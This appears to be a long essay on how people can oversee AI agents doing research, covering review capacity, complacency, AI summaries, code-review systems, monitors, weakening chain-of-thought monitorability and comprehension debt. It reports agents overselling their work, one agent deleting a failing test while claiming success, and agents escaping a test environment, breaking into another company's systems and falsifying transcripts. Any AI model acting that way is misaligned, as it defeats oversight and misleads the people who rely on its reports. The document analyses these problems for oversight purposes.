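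Selective reading works only if people can tell what is worth reading, and agents' output may offer few clues. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes a tool for overseeing automated science and applies it to a collection of papers that an AI system wrote. An automated reviewer gave most of the papers middling scores, so the scores alone would be little help to someone choosing a few to read.

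UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, expects the mistakes of agents doing alignment research to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If training penalises the errors that people notice, the remaining ones will tend to be those they don't. The institute bases this on argument rather than measurement. The prediction seems plausible, and if it is right, a reviewer's sense of what looks suspicious will become less useful over time.

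### Output grows and the number of readers doesn't

Lermen says that the argument does not depend on the precise numbers, and it is most convincing in that form. If output multiplies by 3.3 every year while reading capacity stays the same, the ratio of output to capacity eventually passes 1 in any unit that grows at that rate. Starting from 0.1, it would pass 1 in just under two years. Using a unit that makes the ratio 10,000 times smaller would delay this by less than eight years.

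Hiring could not keep up for long. To hold the ratio steady, a company with 1,000 readers would need about 119,000 four years later. The number of readers may well fall instead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that automation could lead companies to employ fewer researchers, which would leave less human labour for oversight.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have limited capacity and others can produce more work with little effort, review becomes nominal once the volume stays above that capacity. People continue to approve work but no longer really scrutinize it. The argument concerns fields where anyone may submit work, such as scientific publishing. An AI company has more control because it decides how many agents to run and can hold back their work until someone has read it.

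The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic. If so, some code still waits for human review, and the company is giving up some speed for it. The growing ratio of code to human review is therefore partly a choice, though competition makes the slower option harder to choose.

Some kinds of output may also stop growing. Research has probably grown less than code has. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. The estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. A doubling still halves the time available for each piece of work, but is a much smaller problem than an eightfold increase. The number of decisions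 about which model to train or release may hardly grow at all. In that case each decision would probably rest on more work, and the people making it would have to trust more work they hadn't read.

The argument is therefore very strong for tokens and fairly strong for code. It is weaker for contributions, which can get bigger without becoming more numerous.

### Complacency

Even when people have time to read, they may not. Lermen expects people to become complacent about AI research, double-checking less after a few rounds in which the results hold up. Psychologists have documented this pattern in other kinds of automation. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) applies it to literature searches: an agent can find 10 to 50 references in ten minutes, but someone still has to read the papers, and people tend to confirm an automated system's choices instead of questioning them.

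Some of the best numbers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too.

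A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Long sessions may differ from short ones in other ways, but if fatigue caused the drop, a tired reviewer would catch less than a third of what a fresh one does, even with no increase in the amount to read per hour.

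Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. Some rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different. Still, people probably pay more attention to a few substantial items than to a long series of small ones, which is a reason to ask them to review whole contributions instead of single actions.

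Better agents could make complacency worse. A reviewer who reads ten changes a day will find about one fault a day if one change in ten is faulty, but only one roughly every hundred working days if one in a thousand is. It makes sense for her to check less closely in the second case, but she may then be slow to notice when a new model starts making more mistakes, or different ones.

The decline isn't inevitable. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But an engineer who is accountable for ten times as much code as before can't check all of it that carefully.

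### Reading and understanding

People who direct large numbers of agents already cannot read everything the agents write, whether the token ratio is 37 or 10,000. Complacency will lead them to read less than they could.

People who can't read everything the agents write may still be able to understand the research. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that the volume of scientific articles was growing faster than the number of active researchers even before generative AI. Scientists have long worked in fields whose literature they could not read in full, relying on others who knew the rest. To understand an experiment, a researcher needs to know its design, its main evidence and the ways it could be wrong. Explaining these might take twenty pages, whether the agents wrote a million tokens or a billion during the work.

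But someone has to produce those twenty pages. Lermen concludes that oversight needs compression, at a ratio close to 10,000 to 1 and rising. People can't compress the material without first reading it, so other AI systems would have to do most of the work, and their summaries may be wrong. Checking a random sample of the summaries can help, but mainly to find faults that are fairly common.

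## What people learn through AI summaries and AI reviewers

People at AI companies now learn about much of their agents' work from AI systems. An agent usually summarises what it did when it finishes a task, and other agents may read and review the code, as roon described at OpenAI. Monitors check the logs for misbehaviour, and people can ask a model how a piece of code works. Each method gives people part of what they would have learned by reading the work themselves.

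| Method | What the AI system receives | What reaches a person | What the person may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Commands, results and reasoning from a session | A page or less on what the agent did | Failed attempts and small choices |
| Automated review | A proposed change and the code around it | A list of likely bugs | How the code works, and why |
| Monitor | Logs of agents at work | The few cases that look suspicious | Anything about the other cases |
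| Questions to a model | Whatever code, documents and logs exist | Answers | What the person didn't know to ask |

### Agents' summaries of their own work

A person who reads only the summary depends on the agent to report its failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) estimated how often agents oversell their success, for example by declaring an unfinished task done. The study covered 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 3,627 from the staff of Transluce, the research lab where Zhang works. A language model scored each session against a written rubric, counting misbehaviour as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences.

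Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. If every session ends in a summary, someone who receives 50 summaries a week would get a severely misleading one about once a week at the higher rate and about once in twenty weeks at the lower rate. The two collections come from different users, so it is hard to say why the rates differ so much. Zhang also designed the rubric to avoid false alarms about severe cases, so it probably missed some.

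In one session, an agent was updating a program's integration tests, which check that its parts work together. The agent failed to convert one test, deleted it, and then said it had converted the tests. It had mentioned the deletion in its chain of thought, so a person or monitor reading that would have found out.

Accurate summaries can also be harder to read than necessary. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that frontier models overuse constructions that slow readers down, including unusual word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and relative clauses without "that", as in "the file the agent changed". The effect was smaller in essays than in conversations and differed between models. If research summaries overuse the same constructions, they save people less time than their length suggests.

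### Automated code review

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system the company runs on nearly every pull request. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The engineers get one overview comment and notes on particular lines. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. A person reading 150 lines an hour would need nearly seven hours to review a 1,000-line change.

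After Anthropic introduced its AI code reviewer, the share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Most of the new comments presumably come from the AI reviewer, so the increase shows that the code gets more scrutiny, but not that people read more of it. The figures come from a product announcement, which doesn't define "substantive".

The system found issues in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes with fewer than 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, although an engineer who disagrees with a finding may ignore it without marking it incorrect. It also doesn't show how many bugs the system misses.

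Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. These bugs had already got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would be a real improvement, though most would still have reached users.

The result may not carry over to research code. A bug in a chat service often causes a visible failure, which people can trace to a specific change. But reward code that wrongly receives chains of thought keeps running and returns normal-looking scores. Faults like this rarely cause a website incident, so the analysis would have had little chance to include them.

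Automated review is most useful when a bug is hard to find but easy to confirm. In one case, a one-line change to a service looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. The system flagged that the change would break the service's authentication, which checks who a user is. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they wouldn't have caught it alone. Because they could check the warning by looking at one line, they understood the problem as well as avoiding it.

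When automated review finds no problems in a code change, people may learn very little about it. Human review catches mistakes and also leaves a second person who knows the code. Automated review can take over much of the work of catching mistakes, but it doesn't give a second person that knowledge. Anthropic still requires a person to approve each change, and hopes the system will help reviewers cover everything that ships. But it could also lead them to skim changes in which it finds no problems.

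### Monitors that pass on doubtful cases

A monitor is usually a language model that examines an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. It may block a harmful action or alert a person. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies. Companies often build them from their own models.

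A monitor can examine a much larger share of agents' activity than people know about. Suppose agents complete 10,000 sessions in a day, and a monitor examines all of them and passes 100 to people. Coverage is 100%, but people look at only 1% of the sessions. If ten sessions contain serious misbehaviour and the monitor flags nine, the tenth is among the 9,900 that nobody opens. A random check of 100 of those would have about a 1% chance of including it.

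The company could set the monitor to send more cases to people. But people who get too many requests tend to stop checking them closely, as Anthropic found when Claude Code asked its users to approve each action.

Coverage still matters, because a monitor can't catch anything while it is switched off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later finding that its current monitor, which it wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

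In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure of its ability to oversee what agents do on its systems and to intervene. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to track such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

monika_j and Hobbhahn want outside evaluators to check whether monitors run everywhere that a company uses agents, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether the monitors themselves deserve trust. The last question matters when the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model. People could use these tests to judge how much to rely on the monitor, but the tests wouldn't help anyone understand the research that the agents were doing.

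### Asking a model instead of the author

In an Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers reported using Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn about the codebase. This probably helps them understand individual pieces of code much better, because a model answers immediately, at whatever level of detail they want, and they can keep asking follow-up questions.

People who ask Claude instead of a colleague get a faster answer, but they may learn less about other people's work. Anthropic quotes an employee who described small favours between colleagues as a "gift economy", in which each request for help also created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude doesn't create this awareness.

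A human author may also know things that nobody wrote down, such as why the obvious design failed when she tried it first. A model has only the files and logs, and if they don't include the reason for a choice, it may supply a plausible one that played no part in the decision.

Agents' logs often include their failed attempts, so a model with access to the logs might give a better account of the work than a person could from memory. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows both the usefulness and the limits of such records. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and, as Henry recounts, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, which is more evidence than most groups of human intruders would leave.

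But the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, because it was no longer available, even to OpenAI's own researchers. A company that relies on asking its models about old work therefore has to keep those models, along with records that agents can't change.

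### The comparison with compilers

Some programmers think people can stop reading code and still understand it. In *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, Huntley (2026) argues that for forty years, people in computing assumed a human reader, writer or operator. Huntley hasn't written code by hand in two years, and thinks software now only has to be explainable to people.

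Compilers are the best precedent for this view, because programmers understand their programs without reading the machine instructions. If something goes wrong, they use other programs to find out what the machine is doing. On this view, a researcher who directs agents has moved up one more level of abstraction. She works with designs, results and explanations, and looks at the code only when she has a reason to. Because agents record so much of what they do, she might understand an agent's experiment better than she used to understand a colleague's.

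This is a reasonable description of how a careful researcher can work with agents, but it makes the explanation sound more reliable than it is. A compiler starts from text that a person wrote, and that text determines what the program must do. So many people use the same compiler that they tend to find its errors, and an error usually recurs when someone compiles the same code again.

A summary shortens work that nobody has read, perhaps by a factor of thousands, so many different pieces of work could have the same summary. Suppose an agent reports that it "added a model to grade the finished documents, and all tests pass". That is true whether the code sends the grader only the documents or also sends the chain of thought. The second version is unsafe, but a reader can't tell which one the agent built unless the agent mentions it or she knows to ask.

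The reliability of an explanation also depends on the competence and honesty of the model that gives it. Training may reward agents for appearing to succeed, which could be one reason they oversell their results. Having a second model write the summary helps, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

Shared blind spots can limit how much AI reviewers help. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes have a fault, and that an AI reviewer catches 80% of faults. If every fault has the same chance of getting past each reviewer, 10 changes will still be faulty after one review and 2 after two. Now suppose that half of the faults are ones that neither the author nor any reviewer can recognise, and that each reviewer catches 80% of the rest. Then 30 changes will still be faulty after one review and 26 after two, and adding more reviewers could not bring the number below 25.

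Nobody has published a good estimate of this overlap for research code. It is far from total, because Claude wrote much of the code in which Anthropic's Claude reviewers found bugs. A model reviewing code with a fresh context can find errors it missed while writing. Using another company's model for some reviews would probably reduce the overlap further, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

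People can also check an explanation against the code while they can still read it, but that may not last. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit argues that AI-written code looks familiar only because the models learned from code that people wrote. Programs for chess and Go first imitated human play, but after training against themselves, they made moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects AI-written code to become similarly hard to understand as training comes to reward performance more than imitation.

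So far, the trend at Anthropic is toward code that people can understand. The company counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it, and it expects Claude's code to be better than human code within a year. A company can keep asking for readable code and train its models to write it, but it would have less reason to once few people read the code. People who stopped reading code might also lose the skill they need to check an explanation of it.

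### Chains of thought are becoming less reliable

Summaries and monitors work better when the agent has written out its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers invest in monitoring chains of thought for signs of intent to misbehave. They warned that the ability to do this might be fragile and that developers' decisions could affect it.

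By September 2026, Pachocki had written that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He said this was because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at shaping their own reasoning, he said, and can do more without writing it out.

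OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), supports the last two reasons. The researchers measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what they write in one. Better pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) and some changes to the network's design improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write in one. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

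Pachocki co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent confirmation of his view. UK AISI provides independent confirmation from its own tests of unreleased models, in which staff tracked the properties that make agents easy to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

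People can still learn what an agent did from its commands and the code it changed, but without its written reasoning they lose evidence about why. If the agent that deleted the failing test had written no reasoning, the missing test would still have shown up in the code, but a reader couldn't have told whether the agent knew it was hiding a failure. The reasons also matter in ordinary research cases, for instance when someone asks why an agent dropped part of a dataset.

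Tools that examine a network's internal activity might eventually fill this gap, and Pachocki hopes to combine them with monitoring of written reasoning. These tools are not ready to replace that monitoring. Henry cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length.

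Pachocki expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) takes this to mean that companies will slow down by choice or governments will force them to. Companies could also carry on with less confidence than before, especially if their competitors do.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, people can vouch for a result without understanding why it is true. With a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. People have to trust that program and make sure the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it means. They don't have to read the proof, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

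Suppose an AI system produces a long Lean proof that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that returned an empty list every time would satisfy that statement too. So a mathematician has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Noticing this takes some expertise, but far less time than following the proof.

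In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) notes a concern that a recent batch of AI-written proofs from OpenAI doesn't provide insight. A mathematician can learn from a Lean check that a theorem is true, but not which idea makes the proof work or where else that idea might apply. Letovsky hopes that research on how people understand programs can help, because logicians have found a close correspondence between proofs and programs. His own doctoral research in the 1980s used transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software.

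Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean, because nobody can state its claims precisely enough for a program to check. A researcher may want to know whether a new mix of data makes a model more useful, or whether a training environment rewards honest work, but "useful" and "honest" have no formal definitions. Many claims are also about how a trained network will behave in new situations, which people have to find out by experiment.

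People can check some engineering results without fully understanding them. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. An engineer can measure the speed and run the checks without understanding all of the new code. This gives her good reason to trust it, though less than a proof would, because the checks cover only the cases someone thought to include.

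When the goal is less precise, a good score can leave out what people most want to know. In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from 0%, the weaker model's own performance, to 100%, the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours. However, their result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic deploys, which people couldn't have learned from the score.

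## How work that nobody understands builds up

When a company accepts work based on a score or a summary, it usually keeps using that work. Agents build on the code, and researchers plan new experiments around the result. If nobody understood the work when the company accepted it, probably nobody will understand it a year later, and by then much more may depend on it.

Comprehension debt, or cognitive debt, is the gap between the work an organisation depends on and the work that anyone in it understands. The gap carries over from one quarter to the next, so a year of hurried work can leave one that takes much more than a year to close.

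### A simple balance

The debt grows when people accept new work they don't understand, and also when they forget old work or leave the company. It shrinks when they study old work or delete it. Rewriting helps too, provided someone understands the new version. For any quarter:

*debt at the end = debt at the start + new work nobody understands + understanding lost − old work studied − unexplained work deleted or rewritten*

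Suppose a team depends on 1,000 pieces of work and understands 800 of them, so its debt is 200. Over the next quarter, it produces 100 new pieces and understands 90 of them. It also forgets how 5% of the original 800 work, or 40 pieces, so the debt grows by 50. In the same quarter, the team studies 30 old pieces until it understands them and deletes 20 that nobody understood. That removes 50 from the debt, which stays at 200.

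Now the team starts using agents, and its output rises to 200 pieces in the first quarter and 500 in the fourth, while everything else stays the same.

| Quarter | New pieces | Understood at the end | Not understood (the debt) | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 1 | 200 | 880 | 300 | 75% |
| 2 | 300 | 956 | 504 | 65% |
| 3 | 400 | 1,028 | 812 | 56% |
| 4 | 500 | 1,097 | 1,223 | 47% |

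The team understands more pieces than it did a year earlier, but less than half of what it depends on. If output then fell back to 100 pieces a quarter, the debt would still grow by about 15 a quarter, because the team now understands more pieces and so loses its understanding of more of them each quarter. If the team stopped producing and studied 120 old pieces a quarter, it would need about four years to bring the debt back to 200.

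These figures are invented, and agents could make studying old work much faster. Deleting unused work might help even more. If half of the 1,223 pieces were unused, the team could remove them in a week, though someone would first have to confirm that nothing relied on them.

One resignation can also end a company's understanding of a whole area, so departures don't always have the small, steady effect assumed in the balance. Such a loss is more likely when an AI reviewer has replaced the second person who used to know the code.

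### From Naur to Storey

Long before coding agents, Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' "theory" of the program, and that the code and documentation are secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real-world activity it supports, justify the way they built it, and see how best to change it.

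In one of his examples, a second group of programmers set out to extend a compiler to a slightly larger language. They had the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the original programmers. Even so, several of their major proposals ignored features that the documentation covered at length, and would have ruined the program's structure with patches. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without help from the original group. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

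Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has dissolved. It can keep running and giving useful results, and people discover the problem when they need to change it. He also wrote that nobody can rebuild the theory from documentation alone. That seems too strong, since programmers do sometimes work out how an abandoned system functions, and Naur himself discussed what reviving a program might cost.

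In February 2026, the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey applied Naur's idea to software that agents write. She described a team of students on an entrepreneurship course who had been adding features quickly. By week seven or eight, they could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey met with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

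This is one team, and Storey doesn't say how much of its code came from AI, so the case is better evidence of how the debt affects a team than of how often AI causes it.

A month later, Osmani (2026) retold the story in *Comprehension Debt* and called the problem by that name. He puts much of the blame on speed, since a junior engineer with an agent can now produce code faster than a senior engineer can check it.

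### Clean code and passing tests

The more familiar term, technical debt, refers to shortcuts in the code that make later changes slower and harder. Programmers often take these shortcuts knowingly, and they notice the effects in slow builds and tangled dependencies. Comprehension debt concerns what people know, so a team can have a lot of it even when its code is clean. Reducing technical debt can even increase comprehension debt. If an agent reorganises a messy program overnight, the technical debt falls, but the engineers who understood the old version may not understand the new one.

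Passing tests can hide the problem, because people write tests only for failures they have thought of. Osmani's example is an item that turns completely transparent when a user drags it across the screen, which nobody had thought to test for. Agents can also change what a program does and then update hundreds of tests to match. All the tests pass, but someone still has to decide whether the new behaviour is right.

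In AI research, this could go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the scoring code for a set of office tasks gives zero when the model fails to produce a document. An agent changes the code to skip such cases, which stops a recurring error message, and updates the tests to match. The model in training is now no longer penalized for failing to produce a difficult document. An engineer who remembered why missing documents scored zero would have objected, but if she has left, the updated tests won't reveal the problem.

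Storey lists some warning signs. People hesitate to change things for fear of side effects, they rely on knowledge that only one or two colleagues have, and the system begins to feel like a black box. Hesitation may be a less useful sign in a company where agents make the changes, since an agent will usually attempt whatever someone asks.

### Interest on the debt

People find it harder to judge a change when they don't understand the code around it. A reviewer who doesn't know what the rest of the scoring code does can't tell whether skipping a missing document is harmless. She either spends longer on the change or approves it without really understanding it, which makes the next change harder to judge. A commentary from the publisher O'Reilly compares AI-written code to legacy code, which programmers inherit after its authors have gone, except that AI-written code is like this from the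 first day.

To include this effect in the simple balance, suppose the number of new pieces the team can absorb each quarter is proportional to the share of pieces it already understands. After four quarters, the debt would be about 1,270 pieces instead of 1,223, so nearly all of the first year's debt comes from the volume of new work. But by the end of that year the team could absorb only about 51 new pieces a quarter instead of 90, so cutting output would help it less than before.

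People may also lose the skill that checking requires. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants, where automation took over the routine work and left operators to handle the rare emergencies, for which they no longer got any practice. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who get worse because they stop practising from beginners who never become good. The best experimental evidence concerns people learning something new.

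### A trial of learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers. All used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, although The Next Web describes the group as mostly junior.

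After a warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that keeps ticking while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete solution on request. Shen and Tamkin asked both groups to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which covered the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

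Osmani reports that the AI group scored about 50% and the other group 67%. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as both 4.15 points out of 27 and 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The difference is substantial, at roughly three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished the second task and four people in the other group ran out of time.

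The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned how the library works by solving these errors themselves.

Scores also varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

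| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

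The two highest scorers let the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it. A researcher who directs agents could do the same. But the groups were very small, and participants chose how they worked, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

The trial lasted about an hour, and the participants did not need to use Trio afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people are even less involved in the work, but they did not test this. The trial also did not measure whether experts forget what they already know.

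Other studies also show that how people use AI makes a large difference. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, though they may have found the puzzles harder to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those connected to two elite competitions, probably because competitions that ban AI select people who use it to learn rather than to avoid practice.

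Frontier companies also select heavily for skill, so their researchers may lose less than the average programmer. They may also gain in some respects. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) found that people learned new skills with AI and wrote down knowledge they had previously kept in their heads, because the agents needed it. Those notes could help colleagues too, though even good documentation can fail to convey a lot, as it did with Naur's compiler.

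Nobody has measured AI's overall effect on people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can detect learning but are small, while companies' usage logs cover huge numbers of people but record only how they apply the skills they already have. The evidence so far doesn't prove that AI is eroding skills on a large scale, but it makes it risky to assume that people who supervise agents will stay good at it without practice.

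### Testimony from the companies

Direct evidence of comprehension debt inside frontier companies consists of a few personal statements. Daniel Selsam said that OpenAI's researchers are losing the ability and the will to own model-driven work, and he is well placed to know. According to his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he has worked on AI for over fifteen years, nearly five of them at OpenAI, and was one of the early developers of the proof assistant Lean. As Bodkin and colleagues quote him, staff throughout the company's technical work increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". If so, they are losing a way to notice when the models are wrong. But Selsam was writing to warn the public, and his main subject was that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them.

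An anonymous employee quoted in Anthropic's report on AI-driven development said that on good days everything is automated and they feel that nothing they do matters. On other days everything breaks, they don't understand why, and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". This fits Naur's account, in which people discover what they have lost only when something has to change. But this is one person's description of a bad day, and Anthropic chose to print it alongside more cheerful remarks.

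People can also become responsible for work they neither made nor understand. Every, a technology publication, reports that staff across OpenAI now use AI to build tools on the company's shared data systems. When the tools fail, an infrastructure team inherits them, and one member says "Nobody owns it anymore except us."

These accounts seem sincere, and they come from the two companies that publish the most about automating their research. But we can't tell from them how common the experience is.

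### Whether anyone needs the whole picture

Some engineers think that people can safely understand much less than they used to. *How the Claude Code team does code review*, by Wang, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Osmani (2026), makes the most detailed case. Osmani had warned about comprehension debt seven months earlier. Changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Claude Code has a separate codebase, but its team faces similar pressure and has handed most of the reading to AI reviewers. A classifier estimates each change's risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

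The results so far are good. Between June and September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reversals would still have risen by a fifth, which is a small increase for twice the output. The share reversed misses some faults, because a team can also fix a fault with another change, and nobody reverses a change whose fault they haven't noticed.

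According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team also says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This alone is hardly alarming. Storey accepts that the theory of a large system is usually spread across many people. It matters more whether each important part has someone who understands it, and whether anyone knows how the parts fit together.

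In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the commentator claudenews (2026) interprets the team's answer as being that Claude can explain any part when someone needs it. As with any explanation from a model, the risk is that nobody knows enough to notice a mistake. claudenews cites an example from the team's own account, in which a strong model gave a neat but wrong answer about a reported issue, and the error mattered to users.

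paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In his own work, he had a second model review 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. That is a striking rate, though he may have sought a second opinion mainly on risky changes, and a fresh review by Claude might have caught some of the same bugs.

Haldar offers a broader defence in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, arguing that the word "debt" makes the practice sound worse than it is. Families take out mortgages and businesses borrow to expand, which people in finance call leverage. In Haldar's view, a start-up that may have to abandon its product in three months is right not to study every line of its code. Haldar also appeals to abstraction, and thinks people should aim to understand the right layer for the decision they face.

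But Haldar acknowledges that leverage can also ruin a borrower. A sensible borrower knows how much they owe, and it isn't clear that any frontier company knows how much of its work nobody understands. Haldar also concedes that agents still make mistakes that people have to catch.

### When the debt falls due

People may never need to understand much of this work. If a company deletes a program before anyone needs to change it, nobody has to learn how it worked. The company might also discard the code and have agents rewrite it from a description of what it should do. In 1985, Naur similarly recommended that a new team discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh. He expected this to take no more effort than reviving the old program, and with agents it takes far less.

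However, Naur's new team would have built up a theory of the program while writing it. If agents do the rewriting, nobody understands the new code either. That is acceptable for an internal chart or a file converter, where people can easily see whether it works. It becomes a problem when agents can't repair a failure, or when someone has to decide whether a system is safe and can't tell from the tests.

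Research conclusions are harder to regenerate than code. Agents have become very good at one part of the job, rerunning other people's experiments, but a rerun repeats any mistake in the experiment's design. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

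Suppose an agent tests a new mix of training data on small models and reports that it improves their programming, but some of the test problems were also in the training data. Anyone who reruns the experiment will get the same false improvement. Ten later experiments rely on the new mix, and the company uses it in a large training run. When someone notices the overlap, they can replace the code in minutes, but the company also has to work out which of the ten experiments still hold. Someone who understood the first experiment could probably tell, but if nobody did, the company has to reconstruct the reasoning from whatever records the agents left.

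An agent could test the same claim with a new experiment. For small models, this may be cheap enough to do routinely, which would catch many such errors before they spread. But a company can't repeat its largest training runs just to check a conclusion. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw may be impossible to detect once it reaches a trained model, and that removing it means retraining the model.

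## Whether understanding falls in step with the speedup, before it or after it

How quickly people lose track of AI research depends on the amount of new work, which can grow much faster than the models improve. So if AI doubles the pace of progress, people may lose far more than half of their understanding of new work, and may lose it before the pace has doubled.

### A formula for new work

Suppose a team understands a certain share of the work it produces each quarter. AI then multiplies the team's output by M, and multiplies the amount its people can take in by R. The share of new work they understand becomes:

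*new share = old share × R ÷ M*

R includes everything that lets people take in more, such as longer hours, more reviewers and AI help with reading. The share can't exceed 100%.

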